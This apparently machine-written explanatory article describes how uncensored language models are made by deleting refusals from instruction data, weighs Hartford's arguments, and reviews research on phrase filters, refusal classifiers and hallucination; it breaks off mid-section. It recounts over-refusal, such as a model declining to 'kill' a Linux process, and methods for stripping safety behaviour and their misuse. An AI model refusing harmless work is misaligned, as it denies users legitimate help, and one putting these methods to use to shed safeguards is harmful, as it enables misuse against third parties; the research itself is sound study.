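# How uncensored language models are built from refusal-free data, and why they are hard to compare with censored ones

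## What an uncensored model is and why people make them

An uncensored language model is one built or altered to seldom refuse requests. It usually has the same underlying network as an ordinary chat assistant and much the same training. People first notice the difference in how it responds to requests involving violence, sex, crime or politics. Makers apply the label themselves, and no standard defines how rarely a model must refuse to qualify.

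Suppose a novelist asks for a speech in which a poisoner explains why she would do it all again. An uncensored model writes the speech, whereas a cautious assistant may reply that it cannot write anything that justifies murder and offer a speech about remorse instead.

In 2023 users often complained of refusals like this, and some refusals were sillier. Lambert's textbook on how developers train assistants, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), reprints an early chat model's reply to a user who asked how to kill a Linux process, which means stopping a running program. The model declined to help harm "Linux processes or any other living being". Lambert says such over-refusal (refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one) has since become less prominent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported very low rates of it in several areas of testing in its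 June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A current assistant would quite likely write the poisoner's speech, but it would still decline to explain how to make explosives from household items. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) uses that question, among others, to illustrate the difference between the familiar chatbots and the uncensored ones.

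### From text predictor to assistant

Both of the novelist's models began with pretraining, in which a developer trains a network on a huge body of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. This produces a base model, which only continues text and is not yet an assistant. Lambert gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, prompted with the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continued with George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and the calendar for 2009. An assistant given the same words replied in two sentences.

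Instruction tuning produces most of that change. The developer trains the base model further on pairs of a request and an example answer, still by next-token prediction, but normally corrects the network only for its errors in predicting the answer. If some of the answers are refusals, the model learns to refuse in the same way as it learns to write a recipe.

Many developers then add preference training, most famously reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers to the same request, and the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer they would prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher with the reward model. RLHF trains the model to avoid some answers, in addition to giving it answers to imitate as instruction tuning does. One of its early uses was to make assistants harmless as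 well as helpful.

At the end, the developer releases the chat model. If the release includes the weights, the numbers set by training, anyone can download the model, run it privately and train it further. Some chat models of 2023 had not been through all the stages. Alpaca and Vicuna, two early open assistants, were made by instruction-tuning Meta's base model LLaMA, with much of the training text written by other models.

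The chat template and the system prompt also shape what a user sees. The network still processes a conversation as one sequence of tokens to continue, and the chat template is the fixed text that marks which words are the user's and which are the assistant's. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that runs the main site for sharing models, describes two assistants, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, that share a base model but use different markers. Either would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones, according to the guide. The system prompt is an instruction placed before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. It may give the date, correct an unwanted behaviour, or assign a persona, such as a pirate.

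A refusal can come from how a model is deployed as well as from its weights. Lambert attributes the Linux reply partly to deployment settings such as the system prompt, and notes that chat services now often run separate safety filters that intercept requests and answers. A downloaded model comes without the service's filters and runs under whatever system prompt its new owner writes, so even unaltered, it may refuse less than the same model on a company's website.

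### What the word covers

People use "uncensored" for models trained in quite different ways. Some apply it to a base model, which hasn't been trained to act as an assistant. Such a model has not been taught to refuse requests or to fulfill them, though some base models do refuse when the prompt casts them as an assistant. Given the novelist's request, it might continue with a second request or the rest of a writing-workshop handout instead of answering it.

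The models that made the word "uncensored" popular are base models instruction-tuned on refusal-free data. In his 2023 blog post *Uncensored Models*, Eric Hartford described how he made several of them. He removed refusals and what he judged to be biased answers from the dataset used to train WizardLM, an existing assistant, and then trained LLaMA on the rest as WizardLM's developers had done. The resulting model is a working assistant whose instruction tuning included few refusals.

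Some uncensored models start as released chat models that their developers trained to refuse certain requests. Someone else then partly undoes that training, either by training the model further or by editing its weights directly.

Listings seldom distinguish between the ways models are made uncensored. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026, counted 3,471 original uncensored models. It grouped fine-tuning on refusal-filtered data with direct edits to the weights. For 21% of the originals, the listing didn't indicate the technique, so someone who downloads a model with "uncensored" in its name may have no way to learn how it was modified.

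"Uncensored" also has a political sense. Perplexity made *R1 1776* by further training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to remove Chinese Communist Party censorship. AI laboratories also keep "helpful-only" versions of their own models for safety tests. These versions comply where the public ones would refuse. Anthropic describes one such test, on running influence campaigns, in its system card for Mythos 5.1.

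### Hartford's four reasons

Hartford, a former Microsoft software engineer, later made the Dolphin family of uncensored models, and 404 Media reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz supported his work with a grant. His post is still a convenient statement of the case for uncensored models because each of its reasons can be judged on its own. He uses "alignment" to mean the refusals, evasions and leanings that a model acquires in training.

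Hartford's first argument is about cultural variety. The open assistants of 2023 had learned from answers written by ChatGPT, and Hartford thinks they inherited the outlook of American popular culture from it, with a liberal and progressive bias. He argues that Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each "deserve their model", and that no company's alignment is the one correct alignment. This is an argument for many differently aligned models. Deleting refusals would not produce a Christian model or a Muslim model, because each would presumably decline some requests, though not the same ones.

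Hartford's last reason, composability, connects variety to uncensored models. He argues that to build an alignment of your own choosing, you must start with an assistant that does not already have somebody else's. The model card (the description published with a model) for WizardLM-13B-Uncensored, now under the account name QuixiAI, describes the same plan. The maker removed the moralising answers so that others could add alignment "of any sort" afterwards, for example as a small add-on trained with RLHF. Lambert gives the plan some support. He writes that models that have already been through heavy preference training can be much harder to change, and that it is often best to start from a base model when removing over-refusal. But anyone could already follow that advice with LLaMA, which is a base model. An uncensored assistant saves a small group the labour of instruction tuning, which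 makes it convenient but not the necessity that Hartford's "must" implies.

Uncensored models also have legitimate uses. Hartford's examples are writing a novel like *Game of Thrones*, whose characters commit rape, torture and murder; erotic roleplay; and curiosity about things like how a bomb works. The novel was a good example in 2023 but is weaker now that models refuse fewer harmless requests. The erotic roleplay example holds up better, since 10a Labs found 92 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, most of them small, that use uncensored models for sexual roleplay or storytelling. Hartford is right that wanting to know how a bomb works is different from building one, but a model that answers a curious person's question will also answer a bomb-maker who asks the same thing.

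The remaining reason is ownership. "My toaster toasts when I want", he writes, and a model on his own computer should answer when he asks, without arguing. He limits this argument to models people run on their own machines, a point his critics tend to miss. For popular public services, he calls it "unarguably a good thing" that a chatbot resists dangerous questions.

People have crossed that boundary by offering uncensored models as online services. According to 10a Labs, the commercial service Venice.ai commissioned an uncensored model from the creator of Dolphin and sells access to uncensored models over the internet. In the survey, 110 of the GitHub projects refer to Telegram, a messaging service where an uncensored model can run as a bot that anyone may talk to. The toaster analogy does not apply to people who use such services, because the model runs on somebody else's computer.

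### Misuse and responsibility

Hartford asked GPT-4 to rebut his post and published the result as *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, where he allowed that "both sides have validity" but called his own argument stronger and correct. Human critics' main objection is misuse. In July 2023 the *New York Times* reported fears that chatbots without guardrails would lead to more child sexual abuse material, hate and lies. The First Amendment Coalition's summary of that report includes a warning from Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science, that a propagandist could easily retrain such a chatbot to tell one chosen story in endless variations. 404 Media raised a danger to users themselves, that an uncensored model will answer questions about how to kill oneself. Three years later, Noam Schwartz, the chief executive of the AI security company Alice, told Michigan Public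 that anybody can now run a state-of-the-art model and use it "for great things and terrible things".

Actual misuse of uncensored models is harder to measure than potential misuse. The best available count comes from 10a Labs, which found 1,643 GitHub projects that integrate, recommend or default to an uncensored model. It classed 411 of these (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the missing safeguards. It classed the rest as ambiguous and none as benign. A single AI model did the sorting, and nobody checked a sample by hand, so the error in the 25% is unknown. Because the count covers published software, it gives little indication of how many people ran the projects or what damage followed, and none of what the same people would have done with an ordinary assistant and a cleverly worded prompt. Still, some people plainly choose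 uncensored models because they want help with crime.

Hartford holds users responsible for misuse. He ends his post by telling readers that they are as responsible for what they do with a model's output as for what they do with a knife, a car or a lighter. The QuixiAI card goes further and equates publishing anything the model generates with publishing it oneself. Holding users responsible is reasonable enough for adults who set out to do harm, and the law often treats tools similarly.

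The rule fits other cases badly. In the one that 404 Media raised, the person who bears the responsibility is also the person in danger. The rule also leaves out the maker, who chose to remove the refusals and cannot easily reverse that choice. 10a Labs found that other people repackage each original uncensored model 2.4 times on average, in compressed forms that run on home computers, and that these copies stay available when the original disappears. A maker who regrets a release therefore achieves very little by deleting it. This gives makers a reason to be careful before they publish, and a notice addressed to users does not replace that care. Defenders can correctly reply that the same is true of every open release, including the base models that uncensored models are made from. How far it counts against uncensored models in particular depends on how much the missing refusals add to what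 a determined person could do anyway.

### Uncensored compared with what

Hartford himself thought that his uncensored models still had values. In the card for a later retraining of WizardLM, under the account name cognitivecomputations, he wrote that LLaMA has "inherent ethical beliefs", so no model is "truly uncensored", and promised only that the new model would be more compliant than WizardLM-13B-V1.0. "Beliefs" is a loose word for what a model picks up from pretraining text, which is full of people approving, condemning and declining. A network that has learned to predict such text will reproduce some of it, whatever the later training leaves out. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) takes a similar view of the political censorship in DeepSeek-R1, describing it as neither a detachable mask on a neutral core nor a fixed essence of the model.

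"Uncensored" therefore describes a model relative to another model. For a model tuned on refusal-free data, the natural comparison is the same base model tuned on the full dataset. For an altered chat model, it is the chat model before the alteration. In practice, people often compare whichever two models they have at hand, and these may differ in their base model, the rest of their training data, whether they went through RLHF, and the template and system prompt they run under. If the novelist sees one model write the poisoner's speech and another decline, she can't tell from that alone what caused the difference.

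## Where refusals in training data come from and how they are taken out

In 2023, developers of open assistants used example answers from ChatGPT and related models, known as teacher models, because paying people to write tens of thousands of answers was slow and expensive. ChatGPT's answers included refusals as well as recipes and computer code, so anyone who wanted an assistant that didn't refuse requests had to change the training data.

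### Answers by OpenAI's models

Stanford University's Alpaca dataset began with 175 requests written by people. An OpenAI model generated similar requests, along with answers, until there were 52,000 examples. Vicuna's developers used about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT. Those conversations included requests that ChatGPT had refused.

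WizardLM's training data are derived from Alpaca's. In *WizardLM*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2024) explain that they had ChatGPT rewrite Alpaca's requests over four rounds. In each round, ChatGPT either made a request harder, for instance by adding a constraint, or invented a rarer one on a similar subject. ChatGPT then answered the resulting requests. This produced 250,000 examples, from which the researchers drew 70,000 at random for training.

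Xu and colleagues also treated a rewritten request as a failure if ChatGPT's answer contained the word "sorry" and ran to fewer than 80 words, because such an answer often meant that ChatGPT had struggled with the request. They were concerned with difficulty rather than ChatGPT's moral objections, but their rule also acted as a crude filter for apologies before anyone tried to uncensor WizardLM.

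Many refusals got past the filter. Hartford reprints one from the WizardLM data, in which the user plays a spy who must hide the message "MEET ME TONIGHT" from AI systems by using the last letter of each quotation in a list of five about success. ChatGPT replied that it "cannot assist in any illegal or unethical activities, including espionage", and added a sentence about respecting the law. The filter missed this answer because, although short, it doesn't contain "sorry".

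This answer is poor even for a refusal. ChatGPT gave a bad reason for saying it should not help, since the spy story is a harmless word game. It had a good reason to say it could not solve the puzzle, because the message needs thirteen letters and the five quotations supply only five last letters. A helpful assistant would have pointed that out and perhaps offered to find eight more quotations.

A model trained on this pair also becomes more likely to refuse similar requests, which matters more than whether it refuses the puzzle itself, since few users will ever type it. According to Hartford, a model learns from such examples how to refuse, when to refuse, and what words to use. He compares this to a big brother teaching a little brother.

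A model trained on another model's answers can pick up its stock phrases and use them where they don't apply. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) describe training an assistant on UltraChat, a dataset of 1.47 million dialogues written by GPT-3.5-turbo. The assistant tended to preface its answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when the question was how to clean a car. ChatGPT may have had some reason to use the phrase when a user asked about its life, but the new model had learned it as a general way to begin an answer.

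### How much passes from teacher to student

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) made the best measurements from the period of how much a model inherits from the one whose answers it is trained on. They trained GPT-2 and LLaMA models on ChatGPT's answers, including about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, and varied the amount of data. Before this training, LLaMA wrote a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT wrote one. After training on the most data, it did so in 81%. That is about as close as imitation can get, because ChatGPT wrote a list again in only 83% of those cases when asked a second time.

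Models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its confident tone but not its knowledge. On a standard test of factual questions, the smaller LLaMA model scored 17 before this training and 10 after it.

Models trained on ChatGPT's output seem to pick up its caution along with its style. Gudibande and colleagues tested such models on prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, and found that the output became less toxic as the amount of ChatGPT data grew. They conclude that the models had learned to abstain much as ChatGPT does. This is plausible, but they measured toxicity with an automatic score, which politer wording would lower even if the models never refused. The experiment shows that a model trained on another's output picks up its safety behavior as a whole. It doesn't show how much of that behavior consists of refusals, which matters to anyone who plans to delete only the refusals.

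### Deleting by phrase

The first widely used remedy was to delete the examples that contained refusals. In the spring of 2023, a Hugging Face user called anon8231489123 published a version of the ShareGPT conversations with fewer refusals and disclaimers. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *sharegpt dataset*, winglian asked whether Vicuna's makers would consider releasing a model based on this version, to reduce the number of "as an AI model" answers. Someone replied that a model called vicuna-13b-free had already been trained on the third version of the data, and that a fourth was being discussed.

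The dataset's name, ShareGPT_Vicuna_unfiltered, is easy to misread because "unfiltered" describes the model it was meant to produce. The data itself had been filtered to remove refusals, which were still in the original dataset. Hartford kept the naming convention for his own dataset. In *Comparing two training datasets using sqlite-utils*, the programmer Willison found it "a bit confusing" that the "unfiltered" file had 54,974 examples while the ordinary one had 70,000.

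Hartford adapted the script that had cleaned the ShareGPT data to work on WizardLM's data. The script is a phrase filter that deletes both the request and the answer from the training data whenever the answer contains a listed phrase. His rule was then to train on the remaining examples "in exactly the same way that the original model was trained".

Hartford gives no reason for this rule, but it is a good one. If the base model and the training stay the same, any change in the finished model should come from the missing examples. Few later makers of uncensored models have been as careful, and his WizardLM models are still among the closest that hobbyists have come to a fair comparison.

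Comparing Hartford's uncensored models with the originals isn't a controlled experiment, for two reasons. He set out to remove "biased answers" as well as refusals, so even a perfect repetition of the training would change two things at once. He also didn't always repeat the training exactly. He later published an uncensored version of WizardLM-7B-V1.0 under the account Cognitive Computations. According to its model card, it uses Vicuna's prompt format, whereas the original used a different one. Models learn to respond partly to the prompt format, so a user who finds that the two versions refuse at different rates can't attribute the whole difference to the filter.

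Hartford's next project, the Dolphin dataset of mid-2023, applied the same idea on a much larger scale. It was an open reconstruction of the data Microsoft had described for its Orca model. It combined requests from FLAN, an existing collection of language tasks, with about a million answers by GPT-4 and 3.5 million by GPT-3.5, and he again filtered out refusals, evasions and bias. Other popular collections of that year, such as OpenHermes and Capybara, went through similar cleaning. By then, removing "as an AI language model" from ChatGPT's answers had become routine for people who made open datasets, including many who had no interest in calling their models uncensored.

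### Zephyr, filtered to be helpful

Zephyr is the clearest example of this kind of data cleaning. Tunstall and colleagues at Hugging Face wanted their assistant to stop telling people that it had no personal experiences, and they made no argument like Hartford's about whose values a model should have. They corrected the capitalisation in UltraChat, which was faulty in about 5% of the data, and then applied several filters "to focus on helpfulness" and remove the unwanted answers. This left about 200,000 of the 1.47 million dialogues, which they used to tune Mistral 7B, a base model.

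The result resembled an uncensored model anyway. In Zephyr's model card, Hugging Face reported that removing the datasets' "in-built alignment" had raised the model's score on MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades conversations, and had made it more helpful. It added that the model was therefore likely to produce problematic text when prompted to. A smaller and cleaner dataset might have helped by itself, since the filters removed some 86% of the dialogues, surely not all of them for their refusals. Hugging Face also gave no figure for the gain, so the report is weak evidence that refusals make a model worse, as some enthusiasts for uncensored models believe.

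Zephyr also shows that a teacher can influence a student through preference training. After the instruction tuning, Tunstall and colleagues trained the model on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset in which GPT-4 had scored several models' answers to the same prompts. Their paper prints a few replies from before and after this stage. When asked to write a scam text message, both versions wrote one, but the later version added a disclaimer that the message was fake and intended for education. When asked to roast the user, the earlier version mocked the user's cooking and taste in music, while the later one offered "constructive criticism" about time management.

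These are single samples, and the later model still complied with the scam request. But they suggest that training on GPT-4's preferences restored some of the caution that the filters had removed from GPT-3.5's answers. A developer who cleans only the instruction data and then trains on a cautious model's ratings may undo part of that filtering.

### Recognising a refusal without a list

A phrase filter can find only the wording its author thought of. The alternative is a classifier, a model trained to judge from the whole exchange whether an answer is a refusal. Classifiers need examples, and von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, collected more than 8,600 from public training datasets. They started with a small set of known refusals, searched the datasets for answers with a similar meaning, had a language model check the candidates, and repeated the search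 with the enlarged set. Human annotators then sorted the refusals into categories, starting from labels GPT-4o had suggested.

The classifiers' training data was supplemented with a large number of artificial refusals in varied wording. Some were "soft" refusals, which decline gently and propose something else without saying no. The cautious assistant that offered the novelist a speech about remorse gave a soft refusal. A phrase filter would catch that reply only if it included a stock apology.

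A classifier's larger advantage is that it can tell one kind of refusal from another. Von Recum and colleagues sort refusals into 16 categories in two groups. The "should not" group covers topics such as privacy, illegality and sexual content. The "cannot" group covers requests that the model lacks the means to fulfil, such as fixing a program that the user forgot to paste in. A dataset maker could delete the "should not" refusals and keep the reply that asks for the missing program. This seems well worth doing, since a model trained without examples of admitting to missing information may learn to make something up.

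The two groups overlap. A text-only model asked for a gory picture could cite both its content policy and its inability to draw, and von Recum and colleagues abandoned mutually exclusive categories. The spy's puzzle is also hard to classify. A classifier would probably put ChatGPT's answer under "should not", because that is the reason ChatGPT gave, although the better reason was that there were too few letters.

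A classifier also doesn't settle which refusals should be removed, a question von Recum and colleagues deliberately leave aside. They offer their classifiers as a way to make models safer and more reliable. A developer could use them to find and fill gaps in a dataset's refusals, or to remove the refusals in order to make an uncensored model.

### What is left where the refusal was

Deleting refusals has the same effect on training whether a program finds them by phrase or by classifier. If the maker deletes the spy example, the model is trained neither to refuse the spy nor to help him. Its response will depend on what it learned in pretraining and on how it generalises from the remaining examples. If nearly all of those show compliance, the model has been trained heavily to comply, but with other requests.

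Replacement keeps the request and supplies a different answer. For example, someone could rewrite ChatGPT's reply to explain that the message needs thirteen quotations and suggest where the extra eight might go. The new pair trains the model to help with this request and, by generalisation, with others like it. Deletion and replacement can both produce a dataset with no refusals, and people call both kinds refusal-free, but only replacement adds examples of answering requests the teacher refused.

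Rewriting a refusal has this effect only if the new response answers the request. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) examined 256 examples from a common safety-training dataset and found that most of the refusals had two parts, a statement that declines and then an explanation. An editor could cut the first part and keep the second. In the spy example, that would leave a remark about the importance of the law, which a phrase filter wouldn't catch and which wouldn't help the spy. A dataset with many such remarks would appear to contain no refusals but would still teach a model to lecture.

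A developer who doesn't want to rewrite thousands of answers can send the requests to another teacher model that refuses less, which is easy to automate. But the new teacher's abilities and habits affect every answer it writes, including the harmless ones. Results from Xu and colleagues suggest how large this effect can be, although they were not studying refusals. When they built the WizardLM data with Llama-2-70B-Chat instead of ChatGPT, the resulting model's average over nine benchmarks fell from 59.0 to 56.3, and its score on a coding test fell from 24.0 to 19.5. Using the new teacher only for requests that the old one refused would limit the damage, but the dataset would then mix two writing styles.

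An uncensored model can itself serve as the teacher. Hartford's Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored has already generated text for safety research, according to von Recum and colleagues. It produced the requests in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing whether models resist them.

The most direct way to teach compliance is to add requests that ordinary assistants refuse, each with a full answer. Unlike the other methods, this puts the refused material in the dataset itself. Deleting every refusal to explain bomb-making leaves nothing about bombs in the data, but if a maker adds answers to such requests, anyone can read the instructions in the file, whether or not they train a model on it.

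Adding examples might also improve a model's competence at the subject, which deletion cannot do. The evidence is indirect. Gudibande and colleagues found that broad ChatGPT data did not improve their models' factual knowledge, but that about 6,000 narrow question-and-answer pairs, on subjects such as film actors and sports results, raised the smaller LLaMA model's score on the matching test from 17 to 22. If dangerous subjects work the same way, a dataset that concentrates on one of them could make a model better at it as well as more willing to discuss it.

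### Hermes 4 and data made from scratch

By 2025 the makers of some low-refusal models had mostly stopped cleaning other people's datasets and were generating their own. Nous Research, which makes the Hermes models, calls Hermes 4 "neutrally-aligned" and avoids the word "uncensored". *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes about five million training examples, most of them new, together with a significant part of the dataset for the previous version, Hermes 3. Nous tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and 405B to make the larger models and Alibaba's Qwen3 14B to make the smallest.

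Many of the new examples began as passages from the web. A program rewrote each passage as another kind of text, for example by turning a Wikipedia article into a rap song. It then wrote a request inspired by the new text and had a model answer that request. A second model graded the answer for qualities such as relevance and tone. If the answer failed, the program tried again, and after too many failures it discarded the example.

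The description of the data mentions no step for finding and removing refusals, but the dataset may not need one. A grader that checks for relevance would presumably fail an answer that declines to analyse a rap song, so the quality check could filter out some refusals.

Teknium and colleagues took some of the answers used to train Hermes 4 from DeepSeek-R1, which often refuses requests. They compared the models on RefusalBench, their own test of 166 prompts that commonly draw refusals. A higher score mostly means fewer refusals, although the test rewards refusing in three of its 32 categories, including suicide and self-harm. A version of R1 scored 16.7, while the largest Hermes 4 model scored 57.1 in its reasoning mode. The difference is surprising because the ShareGPT models suggested that a student might end up about as cautious as its teacher.

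The most likely explanation is the choice of requests. In the report's example, a user wants help with a slow dashboard for tracking disease on poultry farms. R1 has no reason to refuse that, so its answer contains no refusal for Hermes to learn. A student model is trained on the teacher's answers in the dataset, not on those the teacher would have given to other requests. ShareGPT contained many refusals because the public had asked ChatGPT for all sorts of things. ChatGPT would have refused very few coding and mathematics problems.

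This can't be the full explanation, because harmless data alone would give Hermes 4 no direct training on requests like those in RefusalBench. The examples carried over from Hermes 3 may have supplied some, and the starting models contributed whatever tendencies they already had. Teknium and colleagues don't separate these influences, and their method makes it hard for anyone else to do so. WizardLM-Uncensored's training data were filtered from a dataset that still contained refusals, so a sceptic could train a model on each version and compare them. Hermes 4's new data weren't filtered from such a dataset, so nobody can make a censored counterpart by putting the refusals back.

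## What a phrase filter deletes by mistake and what it leaves behind

WizardLM's original training file and Hartford's filtered version are both public, so anyone can compare them to see which examples the phrase filter removed. Willison did this in May 2023. Of the original 70,000 examples, 15,026 (21.5%) were missing from Hartford's version.

Willison read the deleted examples ten at a time, in random order, and soon found some that seemed to have been deleted by mistake. In one, a user asked for the most frequent digit in a text but forgot to include the text. ChatGPT apologised, explained that it couldn't answer without the text, and asked for it, as a good assistant should. Hartford's script deleted the exchange because the answer contained "I'm sorry," which was on its list.

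The list also included "respectful", "morally" and "I am an". Hartford presumably added the first two to catch lectures and the third to catch "I am an AI". But a program that only matches text would also delete a guide to writing a respectful complaint, an essay on a morally ambiguous hero, or a cover letter that begins "I am an experienced nurse". It would even delete the novelist's speech if the poisoner opened with "I'm sorry, my love", although an uncensored model is supposed to learn to write such speeches.

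Willison didn't count the mistakes, but the file sizes he reported suggest there were many. The deleted examples took up 34 megabytes, or about 2,260 characters each, while the ones Hartford kept averaged about 1,730. Refusals are usually short. In the collection that von Recum and colleagues drew from other public datasets, the average request was 713 characters long and the average refusal 377. If the filter had removed mostly refusals, the deleted examples should have been shorter than the rest. They were about 30% longer, probably because many were long, ordinary answers, which have more chances to contain a listed phrase. Another possible reason is that WizardLM's developers had their own rule against short apologies, which would have raised the average length of the apologies that remained. But that rule evidently missed some, since the reply about the digit is both short and apologetic.

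### Two kinds of error

A phrase filter can mistakenly delete a useful example (a false positive) or keep a refusal (a false negative). The figures in this table are invented to show how these errors can add up in a dataset of 10,000 examples, of which 500 are refusals.

| | Deleted | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals (500) | 450 | 50 false negatives |
| Useful answers (9,500) | 570 false positives | 8,930 |

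This filter finds 90% of the refusals and wrongly matches only 6% of the useful answers. But because useful answers outnumber refusals by 19 to 1, 570 of the 1,020 examples it deletes, or 56%, are useful.

Adding phrases to the list removes more refusals but also deletes more useful answers. Suppose that adding "respectful" would catch 20 of the 50 remaining refusals but also match another 200 useful answers. The filter would then delete ten useful answers for each extra refusal it caught. Someone who wants as few refusals as possible might still accept this, because a dataset with thousands of recipes would have plenty left after losing a few.

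A filter that looks for apologies and moral vocabulary affects some subjects more than others. It will rarely delete a recipe, but it will delete letters of apology, discussions of ethics and dialogue in which characters introduce themselves. It will also delete honest admissions that the assistant can't do what the user asked, which may be the most serious loss.

### "Should not" and "cannot"

The reply about the missing text is a kind of refusal, so whether the filter was wrong to delete it depends on which refusals the maker wanted to remove. Hartford objected to moralising, which von Recum and colleagues put in their "should not" group. The reply belongs in their "cannot" group, under missing context, like the answer to a user who asks for the nearest restaurant without giving a location.

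Other "cannot" refusals concern events after the model's training data ends, facts that nobody knows (such as the colour of Alexander the Great's eyes), and questions with a false premise (such as who the Pope of Maxvorstadt, a district of Munich, is). In others, the assistant explains that it has no favourite colour. A maker could reasonably keep all but this last kind, which resembles the stock phrases that Zephyr's developers removed.

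A phrase filter can't make this distinction, because ChatGPT apologised in much the same words whatever its reason. It called itself an AI language model both in the reply about the digit and when it objected to a request on moral grounds.

Even people find it hard to sort refusals by reason. When von Recum and colleagues had four annotators label the same 501 refusals, all four agreed on a single category in only 27% of cases. Many of the refusals gave no reason, so the annotators had to guess it from the request. The researchers' best classifier chose the majority's category 52% of the time, about as often as the best general-purpose language model they tried. They couldn't test OpenAI's o1 properly because it often refused to classify the refusals. Separating only "cannot" from "should not" is probably easier than these results suggest, since the sample favoured unusual cases and the scheme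 has many categories. But a classifier would still delete some honest admissions and keep some moral objections.

A model may not fully separate the two kinds of refusal either. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that models relied mainly on one shared internal pattern whether they declined for lack of knowledge or for safety, with clear differences only in the network's final layers. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) put more weight on the differences, finding that safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals over missing abilities or unclear requests. If the two kinds do share a mechanism, a model that learns never to object on moral grounds might also become less likely to admit ignorance, even if its maker kept every "cannot" refusal in the data. This is a guess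 about filtering, and neither study set out to test it.

### Do the missing admissions lead to invented answers?

A model that has never seen an assistant ask for a missing text might answer "7". No published experiment seems to have tested this directly by removing only the "cannot" refusals from an instruction dataset and counting the answers that the trained model invents. The nearest evidence comes from research on how models learn to say "I don't know".

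Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, trained several versions of the base model Llama 2 7B on trivia questions. They first measured how familiar each question was by having the base model answer it 12 times and counting the errors. One version was trained to give the true answer to every question. Another was trained to give the true answers to familiar questions and "I don't know" for unfamiliar ones. A third was trained to say "I don't know" just as often, but on questions chosen without regard to familiarity.

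As the test questions became less familiar, the first version gave more wrong answers, while the second more often answered "I don't know." The third gave that answer about as often on easy questions as on hard ones. Kang and colleagues conclude that a model responds to an unfamiliar question with the kind of answer it learned to give to unfamiliar questions in training.

This suggests that a phrase filter could encourage guessing. It removes ChatGPT's admissions of ignorance and leaves its confident answers, some of which must contain information LLaMA lacks. The comparison is inexact, because the version that guessed was trained on answers to the unfamiliar questions, whereas a phrase filter deletes the question along with the admission.

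A phrase filter may also delete less of value than one would expect, because ordinary instruction tuning teaches models very little about the limits of their knowledge. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) trained the base model Qwen 3 4B on 3,468 requests answered by volunteers, then asked it for biographies of 500 people. It declined four times, and Wikipedia supported 36% of its claims. The researchers then rewrote the training answers to leave out claims that the base model couldn't reliably recall, and substituted a refusal where too little remained. The model trained on these answers declined 252 times, and Wikipedia supported 56% of its claims.

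The refusals alone don't account for that improvement. In a further test, Becker and colleagues made three training sets, each with the same 302 refusals plus 1,777 ordinary answers, and varied only how many of the factual claims in the ordinary answers the base model already knew. The model declined to write 214 of the 500 biographies when it had known all the claims, 13 when it had known half, and four when it had known none. The refusals therefore had almost no effect on biographies when the ordinary answers taught the model to go beyond what it knew. Putting the admissions back into WizardLM's data might likewise do little by itself, since ChatGPT knew a good deal that LLaMA didn't.

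Deleting the right training examples can make a model more accurate. *Knowledge Verification to Nip Hallucination in the Bud* (2024) found that most of the models it tested hallucinated less after the researchers removed examples that didn't match what the model already knew. A phrase filter does nearly the opposite, removing answers that admit ignorance and keeping ones that encourage guessing.

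Biographies of obscure people are a severe test, though, and requests with something missing are different. When Becker and colleagues gave their ordinarily trained model questions about invented concepts or with false premises, it declined between 44% and 57% of them, depending on the test. A phrase filter might damage this ability. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that larger size or standard training doesn't reliably lead models to decline unanswerable questions and ask for what is missing, but that training aimed at this skill improves it. The few examples in an instruction dataset may teach the skill only weakly, but a small open assistant in 2023 had little other training in it.

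Research on released chat models doesn't settle whether a phrase filter makes models invent more. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (2026) found that one way of undoing safety training made models invent more and another had mixed effects, but neither method works by deleting admissions of ignorance. The evidence so far suggests that a phrase filter causes some extra invention, probably not much, and mainly when the user has left something out.

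### Refusals without the usual phrases

False negatives, the refusals that the filter misses, matter more to someone who wants a model that doesn't refuse. Many are soft refusals. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies the ways models decline, gives examples such as advising the user to have an honest conversation instead of manipulating someone.

Another of the paper's examples contains the phrase "a respectful and non-harmful approach", and Hartford's filter would have deleted it because "respectful" was on the list. A third includes the statement that everyone deserves to be treated with respect. The filter would have kept that example unless it contained another listed phrase. Adding "respect" to the list would delete it, but would also delete many history essays and wedding speeches.

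### Training on the reasons alone

The leftover lectures probably matter, because models don't seem to learn to refuse mainly from the apologies. The best evidence for this is *Refuse without Refusal*, by Minji Kim and Hyounghun Kim. Kim and Kim trained four base models, each on 1,024 ordinary examples from Alpaca and 256 examples in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. Before training, they had a larger language model put every refusal into the same form, with the refusal statement first and the explanation, or rationale, after it.

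They then prepared three versions of the 256 refusals, with both parts, only the statement, or only the rationale. The requests, the ordinary examples and the training settings stayed the same. A model trained on rationales alone therefore never saw an assistant explicitly decline a harmful request, only explain why the request was dangerous, illegal or unkind.

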